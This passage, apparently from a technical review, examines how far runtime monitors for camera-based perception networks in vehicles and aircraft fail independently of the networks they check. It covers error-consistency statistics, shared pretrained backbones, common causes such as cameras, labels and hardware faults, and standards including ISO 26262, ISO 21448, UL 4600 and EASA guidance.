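Keser and colleagues note that a perception network in a car may be proprietary, so the company that builds the monitor may be unable to read the network's internal layers. A foundation-model monitor doesn't need access to those layers, but running a large second network takes computing time. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* suggests checking only every few frames to save time, which would delay an alarm about a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

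How developers combine the two sources of evidence also matters. The YOLO and DINO monitor merges them into one score, so misleading features from the detector can cancel a warning from the foundation model. The runway system keeps its alarms separate and rejects an image if either one goes off. Heavy noise can stop the logit monitor's alarm without stopping the other, but the two monitors together raise more false alarms. On ordinary images, the pair rejected 25% of correct outputs, compared with 8% for the logit monitor alone.

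## Do separately trained networks fail on different images?

A separate monitor is usually another neural network. It shares no weights with the primary network, but it may have learned from the same photographs and labels, and some images are hard for any network. Like the student programs that Knight and Leveson tested, separately trained networks fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent.

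### Measuring error consistency

Two networks that are each right on 90% of images will often be right together, even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency that removes this chance agreement. It applies a statistic known as Cohen's kappa to whether each network is right or wrong on each image:

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

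Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of images on which the networks are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is *c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Kappa is 1 when the networks fail on exactly the same images, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they tend to fail on different images.

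Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate and are both wrong on 6% of images. Each is wrong alone on another 4%, and both are right on the remaining 86%. So *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.86 + 0.06 = 0.92, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and *κ* is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of images.

If both networks have error rate *e*, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is *e* + *κ*(1 − *e*). In the example this is 60%. For very accurate networks it is close to *κ*, so for the same kappa, assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor when errors are rare. With *κ* = 0.56 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the networks would fail together about 560 times in a million images, compared with once if their errors were independent.

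Kappa can reach 1 only if the two networks are equally accurate. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, its maximum is 0.62. Kappa is also unstable on small test sets, a problem that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses. For example, two networks with 90% accuracy each make 16 errors on 160 images. Kappa is 0.58 if they share ten of those errors and 0.44 if they share eight.

### Classifiers trained on ImageNet

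Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with one another and with people. They used ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds of altered picture, the networks' errors coincided more than people's did. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth (121 and 18 layers).

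On the shape-and-texture pictures, *κ* was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. It was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. Newer networks also differ from people. On the distorted images of *LAION-C* (2025), their *κ* with human observers ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet networks on ordinary photographs. On average, the two networks in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent, which gives a kappa of about 0.6. Since the networks' average accuracy was 75.6%, a typical pair was wrong together on about 17% of images, roughly three times the rate under independence.

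Some of this overlap arises because, under ImageNet's scoring, a network is wrong if it names an object that is in the photograph but isn't the labelled one, and other good networks will probably give the same answer. The overlap could be lower for mistakes that matter to a car, but these figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested whether training networks differently reduces the overlap. They compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other networks, most with accuracies between 74% and 78%. The first column of figures below comes from their study, and the other two are calculated from it using 76.2% as ResNet-50's accuracy.

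| Second network | Difference from ResNet-50 | Images only one gets right | *κ* | ResNet-50's errors that it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | New random starting weights | 8.5% | 0.77 | 82% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Design | 11.4% | 0.68 | 75% |
| ViT-B/16 | Design (transformer) | 14.7% | 0.60 | 73% |
| SimCLR | Learns features without labels | 12.8% | 0.65 | 74% |
| ViT-S/16 | Design, larger labelled collection | 12.5% | 0.65 | 70% |
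| CLIP, small, with a fitted last layer | Web images and captions | 16.9% | 0.54 | 66% |
| CLIP, large, zero-shot | Web images and captions | 21.4% | 0.41 | 54% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Web images and captions | 23.0% | 0.37 | 53% |

Even the most different network shared 53% of ResNet-50's errors, compared with about 24% for a network of the same accuracy whose errors were independent. Changing the design alone made a modest difference. The errors of CLIP and ALIGN, zero-shot networks that match images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels, differed much more. But these networks also used different data, a different training objective and usually a different design, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

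Adapting web-trained networks to ImageNet made their errors more like ResNet-50's. Fitting a last layer to ImageNet's labels raised accuracy to about 85% for both large CLIP and ALIGN, but it also raised their kappa with ResNet-50, from 0.41 to 0.48 for CLIP and from 0.37 to 0.47 for ALIGN. Developers who fit a foundation-model monitor to the primary network's own labelled images may therefore lose some of the difference in errors they wanted.

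If a training set lacks some kind of object, every network trained on that set may fail on the object, however many networks there are. Restarting from new random weights adds no information about it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. If a kind of object appears in a share *p* of images, a random training set of *n* images contains none of it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an object in one image out of 10,000 and a training set of 10,000 images, this is 37%. If two networks each had their own random training set of this size, the chance that both sets lacked the object would be about 14%.

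### Object detectors

Object detectors' errors also overlap. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from a simulated car in CARLA and counted missed objects, wrong labels and false boxes as errors. For each pair of detectors, they measured the share of items both got wrong and the share at least one got wrong. The last column of the table is the first share divided by the second.

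| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Share of the pair's errors that both make |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 63% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 62% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 53% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 35% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 29% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 22% |

If two independent detectors were each wrong on 20% of items, both would be wrong on 4% of items, which is 11% of the items that at least one of them got wrong. All these pairs did worse than that. The middle column is only roughly comparable across pairs, because the items include the detectors' false boxes, so each pair is scored on a different set of items.

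Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different designs complement each other better. But SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different designs, had the highest rate of joint errors of all 21 pairs. SSD was the weakest detector in their baseline test. Perhaps weak detectors miss the same small or distant objects whatever their design, although Nagao and Machida do not break the errors down by size or distance.

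Adding a camera helped less than adding a different detector. When YOLOv8n also ran on images from a second camera 30 centimetres to the left, both results were wrong on 15.5% of items. When RT-DETR ran on the original image instead, it and YOLOv8n were both wrong on 9.6%. Five different detectors running on the same image were all wrong on 4.4% of items. If each had been wrong on 20% of items independently of the others, all five would have been wrong on only 0.03%.

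*Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) points out that the usual scores for detectors don't show whether two detectors fail on different images, because they assess each detector in isolation. The paper instead matches the outputs of two detectors with different backbones, object by object, on everyday photographs. The detector that found fewer objects overall still found some that the other missed, so a less accurate network can be a useful check.

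### When both networks start from the same pretrained model

Developers usually download a pretrained backbone and fine-tune it, continuing its training on their own images, rather than training a perception network from random weights. Two teams working independently can therefore build a detector and a monitor from the same pretrained weights. A DINO-based monitor is much less separate from a detector whose backbone also came from DINO than from one with a different backbone. Choosing two different foundation models avoids shared weights, but both models may have learned from many of the same web images.

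Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured the effect on five medical tasks, such as outlining polyps and brain tumours. They froze pretrained backbones, trained small output layers on top, and scored each image by how well the outline matched the correct one. Across the tasks, average correlations between two networks' scores were:

- 0.96 to 0.99 when both used the same frozen backbone;
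- 0.40 to 0.75 when they used different backbones from one family, such as two sizes of CLIP;
- 0.19 to 0.65 when the backbones came from different families.

The first range is unsurprising, since those networks differ only in a small output layer. Backbones from different families could still be strongly correlated, depending on the task. Design alone did not explain the correlations. Five transformers with similar designs but different pretraining had average correlations from 0.24 on one eye-scan task to 0.78 on heart scans.

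Choi and colleagues also convert correlated failures into an effective number of networks. For *M* networks whose failures have an average correlation *ρ*, it is

*M*<sub>eff</sub> = *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*)

Four networks with *ρ* = 0.5 have an effective size of 1.6, meaning they count as 1.6 independent networks. When the study counted scores in roughly the lowest third as failures, groups of four different backbones had average effective sizes between 1.56 and 2.92.

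Two networks that start from the same pretrained weights can still fail on similar images after their whole backbones are fine-tuned. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of networks from the same ImageNet weights on chest X-rays and several kinds of picture. The two networks in each pair disagreed less about which images they got wrong than did a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. Their features also stayed similar. On X-rays, the similarity between features in an early part of the two fine-tuned networks was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for two networks trained from scratch.

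Fine-tuned networks can also keep specific mistakes from pretraining. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with fences. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned such networks on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, then added the shapes to the test images. The shapes skewed the fine-tuned networks' predictions, but not those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

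A simple linear classifier shows why. For an image *x* with label *y*, each step of fine-tuning changes the weights *w* by a multiple of

(*σ*(*w* · *x*) − *y*) *x*

where *σ* turns the score into a probability. The change always points along *x*. If no fine-tuning image contains a certain pattern, training never changes the weights in that direction, and the old response to the pattern remains. Two teams could check their own datasets carefully and still inherit the same weakness.

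Salman and colleagues also planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs used for pretraining. The bias carried over less strongly when they fine-tuned every layer than when they trained only the last one. Adding the square to fine-tuning images of all classes removed the bias, but only when they fine-tuned every layer. They tested networks one at a time, so their results suggest but don't show that a detector and its monitor would fail together on such a pattern.

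Newer models also inherit weaknesses. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) finds that the image backbone of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, reads some areas of an image poorly. Several of these areas match weak areas in SigLIP2, the pretrained model the backbone came from, although further training had reduced or removed other weak areas. Networks may also share a weakness that nobody would think to test. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that pretrained backbones store traces of the camera and image processing in their features, and that these traces affect how the networks classify objects. A change of camera could therefore disturb a detector and a monitor at the same time.

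In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people, but that sharing a pretrained foundation model had mixed effects. With CLIP, failures coincided more when developers trained only a new last layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

Different pretraining does not guarantee different errors either. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) compares networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on radiology images. Their predictions became more alike after fine-tuning on the same medical images, even though their internal features remained different.

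### From shared errors to missed alarms

Error consistency compares two networks doing the same task, whereas a monitor has to flag problems with the primary network's answer. If the monitor is a second classifier that raises an alarm whenever its label differs from the primary network's, it misses an error only when both networks give the *same* wrong label. Kappa counts the networks as agreeing when both are wrong, even if one labels a pedestrian as a cyclist and the other as a tree.

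For this kind of monitor, the overlap sets a lower limit on coverage. In the example of two 90% accurate networks, the first is wrong on 10 of every 100 images. The second is right on 4 of those 10, so coverage is at least 40%. The second is also wrong on 4 of the 90 images that the first gets right, so the false-alarm rate is 4.4%.

The same calculation gives a less encouraging result for Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' networks. A retrained ResNet-50 would catch at least 18% of the original's errors with a false-alarm rate of 6%, while zero-shot ALIGN would catch at least 47% with a false-alarm rate of 16%. ALIGN, which differs more from the original, would catch many more errors, but its false alarms would rise almost in proportion.

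*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tests disagreement alarms with models that read images and click on items in them. Asking GPT-6.1 a second time caught 4 of its 23 errors, and asking a different model caught 14. But the different model also disagreed more often overall. In a version of the test that let the models zoom in, the different model's advantage in missed errors was between 0 and 1.5 percentage points when both alarms accepted the same share of answers.

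A disagreement alarm can't detect an error when the networks all give the same wrong answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six cases in which three separately trained image-and-text models confidently gave the same wrong answer. The cases were selected because the models made the same error, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

A monitor that reads features or confidence scores may detect an error even when both networks make it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests this with language models rather than camera networks, using small classifiers that read each model's features to judge whether a claim is true. When two classifiers both judged a false claim to be true, signals from the individual models sometimes revealed the error. The AUROC for detecting these shared errors was 0.83 on film reviews, but only 0.54 to 0.68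 on three other datasets.

Conversely, a monitor that only measures how familiar a foundation model's features are might raise no alarm even when those features clearly show a pedestrian the detector missed.

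## What must be separated for a monitor to count as independent?

Developers often call a monitor independent because it has its own weights. Safety engineers use the word for at least three properties, and separate weights guarantee none of them:

- Statistical independence: network errors and monitor misses coincide only as often as the product of their separate rates predicts.
- Absence of common causes: no single condition or defect makes both components fail.
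- Freedom from interference: a fault in one component does not spread to the other.

A monitor with its own weights may perform worst in the same fog that causes most of the network's errors, so their failures are statistically dependent. Both may have learned from the same mislabelled photographs, a common cause of errors. If they run on one processor, the network can interfere with the monitor by using up memory the monitor needs.

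A monitor can also be independent without being useful. A device with its own power supply that raised alarms on a random 5% of frames would be independent in all three senses but would catch only 5% of the errors.

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines a common cause failure in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) as the failure of two or more elements caused directly by one event or root cause. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* explains that freedom from interference means that no cascading failure violates a safety goal. Independence is stricter because it also requires that no common cause failure do so. Two components can therefore share a fault and still count as independent if that fault cannot violate a safety goal.

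ISO illustrates the definitions with temperature sensors and processors, so applying them to a neural network is an interpretation. The type of failure depends on where the engineer draws the boundaries. If the backbone counts as part of the primary network, it is a cascading failure when bad features mislead the monitor. If the backbone counts as a separate element that both components use, the same event is a common cause failure. A shared-feature monitor fails the definition of independence either way, unless developers can show that bad features cannot lead to the violation of a safety goal.

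Measuring statistical independence does not show that common causes are absent. Suppose 10% of a car's frames are dark, 10% have glare and 80% are ordinary:

| | Share of frames | Network's error rate | Monitor's miss rate | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 10% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Glare | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Average over all frames | | 0.028 | 0.40 | 0.0112 |

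The product of the two averages, 0.028 × 0.40 = 0.0112, equals the true joint failure rate, so the failures look independent. But darkness is a common cause, which the averages don't show because the monitor never fails in glare. A car that drove only in the dark would have a joint failure rate of 0.08, about seven times the overall rate. Developers therefore need to look for common causes one at a time.

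### The camera and its image processing

Dirt on a lens or a failing sensor can remove a pedestrian from the image before the image reaches the network or the monitor. Both then fail only if the monitor does not recognise the damage. In the runway study, heavy noise cut the logit monitor's coverage to 6%, while the monitor that used image statistics rejected every noisy frame from the same source.

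Image processing can hide the damage from both kinds of monitor. *CoDANN II* (2021), by the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the company Daedalean, gives the example of a very dark image that software brightens to a standard level. The result may contain less information than a photograph taken at that brightness. For instance, if a pedestrian and the road behind have true brightnesses of 10.4 and 9.6, a camera that stores whole numbers records both as 10. Multiplying by ten gives 100 for both, so the pedestrian is still invisible but the image now has a normal brightness.

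A monitor that measured brightness before the correction would detect the problem. A different kind of sensor, such as LiDAR, would remove more of the common cause, since LiDAR provides its own light. A second camera of the same type protects against dirt on one lens, but not against darkness or a processing fault that affects both cameras. This may partly explain why a second camera helped less than a different detector in Nagao and Machida's simulation.

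### Training images and labels

EASA and Daedalean also show an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed R66 helicopters, whose rotors rest on a part with a similar triangular shape. A monitor that learned what helicopters look like from the same images might accept the cone for the same reason, although *CoDANN II* does not test such a monitor.

Using different images removes this cause only if developers also collect them differently. Two teams that each photograph a million street scenes in summer will both have no images of snow. The second team would have to choose other places, seasons or cameras, and check that the two collections do not draw on the same public photographs.

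Bad labels can harm the network, the monitor and the test of the monitor. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 frames, and in 20 of those 50 the annotators also failed to mark the pedestrian. The labels count the detector as right on those 20 frames, so a monitor head trained on similar labels learns not to raise an alarm there. If the monitor catches 24 of the other 30 errors, its measured coverage is 80%, but its true coverage is 24 out of 50, or 48%.

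Montoya and colleagues found many unlabelled people in a standard benchmark's photographs. Developers could look for such omissions by having a second group of annotators relabel a sample of frames under different instructions, or by comparing the labels with LiDAR scans. Monitors that learn without labels avoid this problem in training, but developers still need correct labels to measure their coverage.

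### Pretrained weights and the backbone

Fine-tuning experiments by Salman and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can pass the same mistaken association to a detector and a monitor. Starting the monitor from a model with different pretraining data removes this cause of shared errors. Fine-tuning every layer on images that contradict the association also worked in one of their experiments, but developers can only do this for associations they know about.

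Either remedy requires a record of where each network's weights came from. A detector from one supplier and a monitor from another may both use weights derived from DINOv2 without the car manufacturer knowing.

A monitor that shares a backbone with the network it guards can miss the network's errors, because a fault in the shared features can affect both. Only a second source of features fully removes this problem. Reading from an earlier layer removes only part of it, because the monitor still depends on every layer up to that point. However, a monitor with a separate backbone has no direct record of how the network processed the image.

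### Threshold data and the list of hazards

Developers often use the same validation images to set both the detector's confidence threshold and the monitor's alarm threshold. If most pedestrians in those images are close to the camera, both thresholds will suit close pedestrians. The detector may then drop a distant pedestrian whose score is slightly too low, and the signal that something is wrong may be too weak to trigger the monitor's alarm.

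Contaminated reference images have a similar effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference frames come from a camera with a dirty lens and have the highest alarm scores. A threshold that rejects 5% of the reference frames rejects 50 of the dirty ones and accepts the other 50. The monitor will accept about half of all such frames in service. Using separately collected images for the two thresholds makes a shared mistake less likely, and checking the results by distance, weather and camera may reveal one. The box-scoring study described earlier found that a single threshold can work much worse for some groups of boxes than for others.

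The team first lists the conditions the system should handle. If the list leaves out overturned lorries, nobody collects images of them, trains the monitor on them or tests for them. EASA and Daedalean call an incomplete description of the operating conditions one of the most common pitfalls in real applications of machine learning. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, more than one programmer similarly overlooked the same geometric case.

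*CoDANN II* also explains why checking the data against the list cannot show that the list is complete. Let *π*(*x*) be the listed properties of an image *x*, such as altitude, brightness and the size of the target. If developers sample images correctly from the operating conditions, the values of *π*(*x*) will have the right distribution. But these values can also have the right distribution when the images are sampled incorrectly. For example, a set of runway images could match the expected mix of altitudes and brightnesses perfectly and still include no runway with construction vehicles on it.

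No procedure removes this cause completely. A second group can write its own list of hazards without seeing the first, and reports of real incidents can add hazards that neither group imagined. Some monitors depend less on the list, such as one that brakes for any solid object ahead, listed or not.

Anyone who deliberately sets out to deceive the system can exploit whatever the network and its monitor have in common.

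### Faults in processors and memory

Even a perfectly trained network can fail if the hardware corrupts its numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by only 0.00000006. The larger error would probably push the features far outside their normal range, where a box or distance monitor could detect them, but errors of intermediate size are harder to detect.

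A fault can also disable the monitor without changing the network's outputs. In the earlier toy example, the output head ignored a lorry tyre's unusual texture, but a distance monitor caught it with a squared distance of 64. Suppose a memory fault sets the texture feature to zero for every image. Ordinary shadows average 1 on texture with a standard deviation of 1, so the tyre's squared distance falls to 1 and the monitor raises no alarm. The network's labels and confidence scores do not change, so testing the outputs alone would not reveal the fault.

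Developers can protect against such faults by storing the weights in error-correcting memory, regularly checking them against a checksum, and running a test image whose correct features they know. The test image should also trigger the monitor, because a test that checks only the network's answer would miss the texture fault.

Copying the network protects against some hardware faults but not against learned mistakes. Two identical networks on separate computers would disagree if one computer's memory failed, but if one overlooked a pedestrian, so would the other. Two different networks in the same memory can catch each other's learned mistakes, but a single memory fault can corrupt both.

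ISO makes a related point about lockstep processors, in which two cores do the same work and a circuit compares their outputs after every cycle. An error goes undetected only if both cores fail in exactly the same way. A random fault in one core is unlikely to cause this, but if both cores read the same corrupted weight from shared memory, they will calculate the same wrong result. ISO also gives excess voltage, which can damage several parts at once, as an example of a common failure.

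Interference can affect timing as well as data. A detector that takes longer on crowded frames might delay a monitor on the same processor until it is too late to brake. Reserving processor time and memory for the monitor reduces this risk, and the system can treat a late result as an alarm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* describes how partitioning a chip can stop a fault in one block from spreading to another. It adds that engineers must still rule out the other kinds of dependent failure before calling the blocks independent.

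Hardware engineers also use "coverage" to mean diagnostic coverage, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. A chip with 99% diagnostic coverage can still run a monitor that catches only a fifth of the perception errors.

### What each kind of monitor still shares

The table applies four of these causes to the main kinds of monitor. "Can differ" means that developers must make a further choice to remove the cause.

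| Monitor | Camera | Training images and labels | Pretrained weights | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads scores or features, or adds a head | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Separate network, same training data | Shared | Shared | Can differ | Separate |
| Separate network, other training data | Shared | Can differ | Can differ | Separate |
| Same detector on a second camera | Separate | Shared | Shared | Same weights |
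| Image statistics | Shared | Images only | None | None |
| Distance check with LiDAR | Separate | None | None | None |

Monitors that read scores, read features or add a head all share the same four causes. None of them is more independent than the others by this measure, so developers can choose among them by how many errors they catch. Training a separate network on the same data is only certain to remove the shared backbone, which may be disappointing given the extra computation needed to run a second network.

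The table omits the processor, the threshold data and the list of hazards because they do not depend on what the monitor reads. For example, a LiDAR check can run on the same processor as the detector, and a monitor that reads the detector's features can run on a different one.

The table is useful for deciding which joint failures to test for, but it does not rank monitors by safety. The LiDAR distance check in Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car shared none of the four causes, yet its coverage fell when the controller improved. A monitor in the top row can also do better than one further down, as the logit monitor did on ordinary runway images.

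### NVIDIA's camera monitor

NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* documents a commercial monitor that analyses frames separately from the perception software but reads the same camera streams. One use is at a loading dock, where fixed cameras check for people near an autonomous forklift. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes this use as a safety concept that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has examined, so the example is better evidence of how suppliers design such monitors than of how well they work in service.

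During installation, the monitor records the normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour of each camera's images. In operation, it marks a camera as invalid if its images stay outside the normal range, or if the video stream is lost or corrupted. Other software takes this into account when deciding how the machine should respond.

The monitor does not use the detector's features or confidence scores, and its reference needs no labelled objects. It deliberately shares the detector's camera because it needs images from that lens to detect a blockage. But it checks the camera's condition, not the detector's mistakes, so a worker missed in a sharp, well-lit image would not trigger an alarm.

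The monitor's reference images can also be a common cause of failure. If a lens is slightly foggy during installation, the monitor may learn that fog is normal for that camera, while the detector has to find people through it. A camera that kept sending the same clear frame might also pass, since its brightness and sharpness would be normal. NVIDIA's list of example faults does not include frozen images, although NVIDIA does not present the list as complete.

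NVIDIA has taken several precautions against interference. The monitor treats every camera as invalid at startup until it receives a run of healthy frames, and it reports a camera as invalid if its own analysis fails. It checks each camera separately, so losing one stream does not stop the others.

How separate the monitor's hardware is depends on the computer. On x86-64 machines, the monitor runs on the graphics processor. On NVIDIA's IGX computers, it now uses a separate vision accelerator, whereas version 1.2 could use only the graphics processor. The accelerator is still part of the same computer, so a loss of power would stop both it and the graphics processor. If the accelerator is unavailable, NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* advises running the safety software with the monitor switched off. The forklift system would then lose this check on its cameras.

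### ISO 26262 and a lower safety level

A manufacturer may want to use the monitor to justify less demanding requirements for the network under a safety standard such as ISO 26262. That standard has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D. In ASIL decomposition, developers assign redundant safety requirements to two or more elements so that each can have a lower level. For example, two elements at level B can together meet a level D requirement, but only if they are sufficiently independent. Decomposition does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures.

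Developers justify independence with a dependent failure analysis, in which they look for single events or causes that could defeat that independence. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers this analysis and decomposition, and includes a framework for identifying dependent failures. Corruption of the memory that holds a shared backbone belongs in such an analysis.

A backbone without faults that never learned to represent a lorry tyre is harder to classify. Part 9 does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. Developers could reasonably treat the missing feature as a common cause, but that is an interpretation of the standard.

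The 2018 edition is still current. The consultancy Omnex expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). It lists machine-learning validation and the timing of run-time assurance among the gaps the committees still need to address.

### Standards for systems that fail without a fault

ISO 21448 addresses the harm a system can cause while working as its designers specified, a field called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). When a shared-feature monitor misses an unfamiliar object, the failure fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262. But calling the shared features a common insufficiency of the network and monitor is again an interpretation. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and Omnex expects a formal draft of its successor in late 2028.

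ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers both inadequate outputs and hardware errors in AI components. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so developers have to work out for themselves what its general principles imply for a shared backbone. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

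A worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 by BSI, the British standards body, shows how two analyses could both miss a hardware fault. The example covers only the weaknesses of the learned component in a traffic-sign detector. It assumes that someone else deals with random hardware failures and faults in the computing platform. If the hardware team checks only whether the network's outputs change, neither team will find a fault like the one that removed the texture feature. BSI's division of work is reasonable, but someone still has to trace how a hardware fault affects the monitor's alarm.

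UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe for a particular use. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition. The scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes misleading sensor data and biased training and validation data. These items directly cover several of the common causes above, but the scope must be interpreted further to cover shared learned features.

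### Aviation's approach

Aircraft engineers use ARP4761A (December 2023) to assess system safety. Its common cause analysis has three parts, each with a plausible counterpart in perception. For example, particular risks analysis considers outside events such as bird strikes, and could include ice on a camera. Zonal safety analysis considers equipment in the same part of the aircraft, and could include a detector and monitor that share a cooling fan.

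Common mode analysis looks for ways redundant components could all fail at about the same time. Engineers always include software in the analysis and also consider manufacturing defects, such as a bad batch of resistors. A faulty set of pretrained weights shared by a detector and its monitor resembles a bad batch, but this comparison is an interpretation, because the method was not designed around learned features.

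United Airlines Flight 232 shows why aviation treats location as its own cause of failure. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems, but their lines ran close together near the tail. When the tail engine broke apart in 1989, the damage disabled all three.

EASA's work on machine learning comes closest to discussing shared features directly. *CoDANN II* divides OOD methods into those that use the model receiving the data and those that use only the data. It offers this as a classification and does not require either kind. It also treats the OOD detector itself as a safety monitor that needs statistical analysis much like the main network's.

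EASA and Daedalean are sceptical about using a monitor to justify lower requirements for the network. They argue that recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. If the monitor becomes very complex, developers could probably build a more reliable system by putting that effort into the network. Even a perfect monitor only detects the network's failures and does not make the network do its job. They therefore recommend a high level of assurance for the network, the tracking software and the OOD monitor together, and would not lower it even if another monitor limits the system's behaviour.

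This position is stricter than ASIL decomposition, and it seems safer for shared-feature monitors. If the same backbone supplies both components, developing the monitor to a high standard does not correct errors in the features it receives. The argument is weaker for a simple monitor that uses a different source of information. *CoDANN II* itself describes a taxiing aircraft whose neural network finds the centreline in camera images. One check uses GPS and inertial navigation to stop the aircraft if it strays too far, so it needs neither the camera nor the training images.

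EASA's guidance is still changing. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) lists Issue 2 of the agency's AI Concept Paper, from March 2024, and a proposed Issue 3, from June 2026. The agency also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The overview suggests that a software tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. That principle concerns tools that aviation organisations use, and extending it to a monitor on an aircraft would be another interpretation. Developers would still have to show that the monitor's verification is independent of the causes of the network's failures.

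## How can the dependence be tested in a particular system?

Developers have to run the network and its monitor on the same labelled frames and count the network's errors that the monitor does not flag, because a list of the causes of failure they share does not show how often they fail together.

### A joint test, step by step

1. Define an error in terms of what the machine needs. For emergency braking, it might be any missed pedestrian in the car's path, while a wrong label on a distant tree would not count.
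2. Freeze the network, the monitor, the image processing and both thresholds.
3. Collect frames that nobody has used to train or tune either component, and sort them by condition before looking at any results.
4. Have people label the frames without seeing the network's output, since its boxes could lead them to overlook the same pedestrian.
5. Run both components on every frame and record whether the network was right and whether the monitor raised an alarm.
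6. Report coverage and false alarms for each condition, with confidence intervals.

The frames should follow the operational profile, which gives the probability *O*(*x*) that the machine will meet input *x*. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's failure rate by adding up *O*(*x*) over every input it gets wrong. The joint failure rate adds up *O*(*x*) only over the inputs where the monitor is also silent:

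*P*(joint failure) = Σ<sub>x</sub> *O*(*x*) × 1{network wrong on *x*} × 1{monitor silent on *x*}

Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can list every input, so the test estimates the sum from a sample. Here is an invented result for 10,000 independent frames:

| Condition | Wrong, alarm | Wrong, silent | Right, alarm | Right, silent | Coverage (95% interval) |
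|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90 | 30 | 390 | 7,490 | 75% (67–82%) |
| Fog | 16 | 24 | 152 | 608 | 40% (26–55%) |
| Night | 21 | 9 | 97 | 873 | 70% (52–83%) |
| Rare objects | 3 | 7 | 19 | 171 | 30% (11–60%) |
| All | 130 | 70 | 658 | 9,142 | 65% (58–71%) |

Coverage is 65% overall but much lower in fog. For rare objects, ten failures are too few to show whether the monitor is nearly useless or fairly good.

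As with the easy and hard frames earlier, multiplying the average error rate by the average miss rate underestimates the joint failure rate, giving 0.58% when the true rate in this sample is 0.70%. If the car will drive in fog more often in service than it did in the test, developers should reweight the rows to match instead of using the total.

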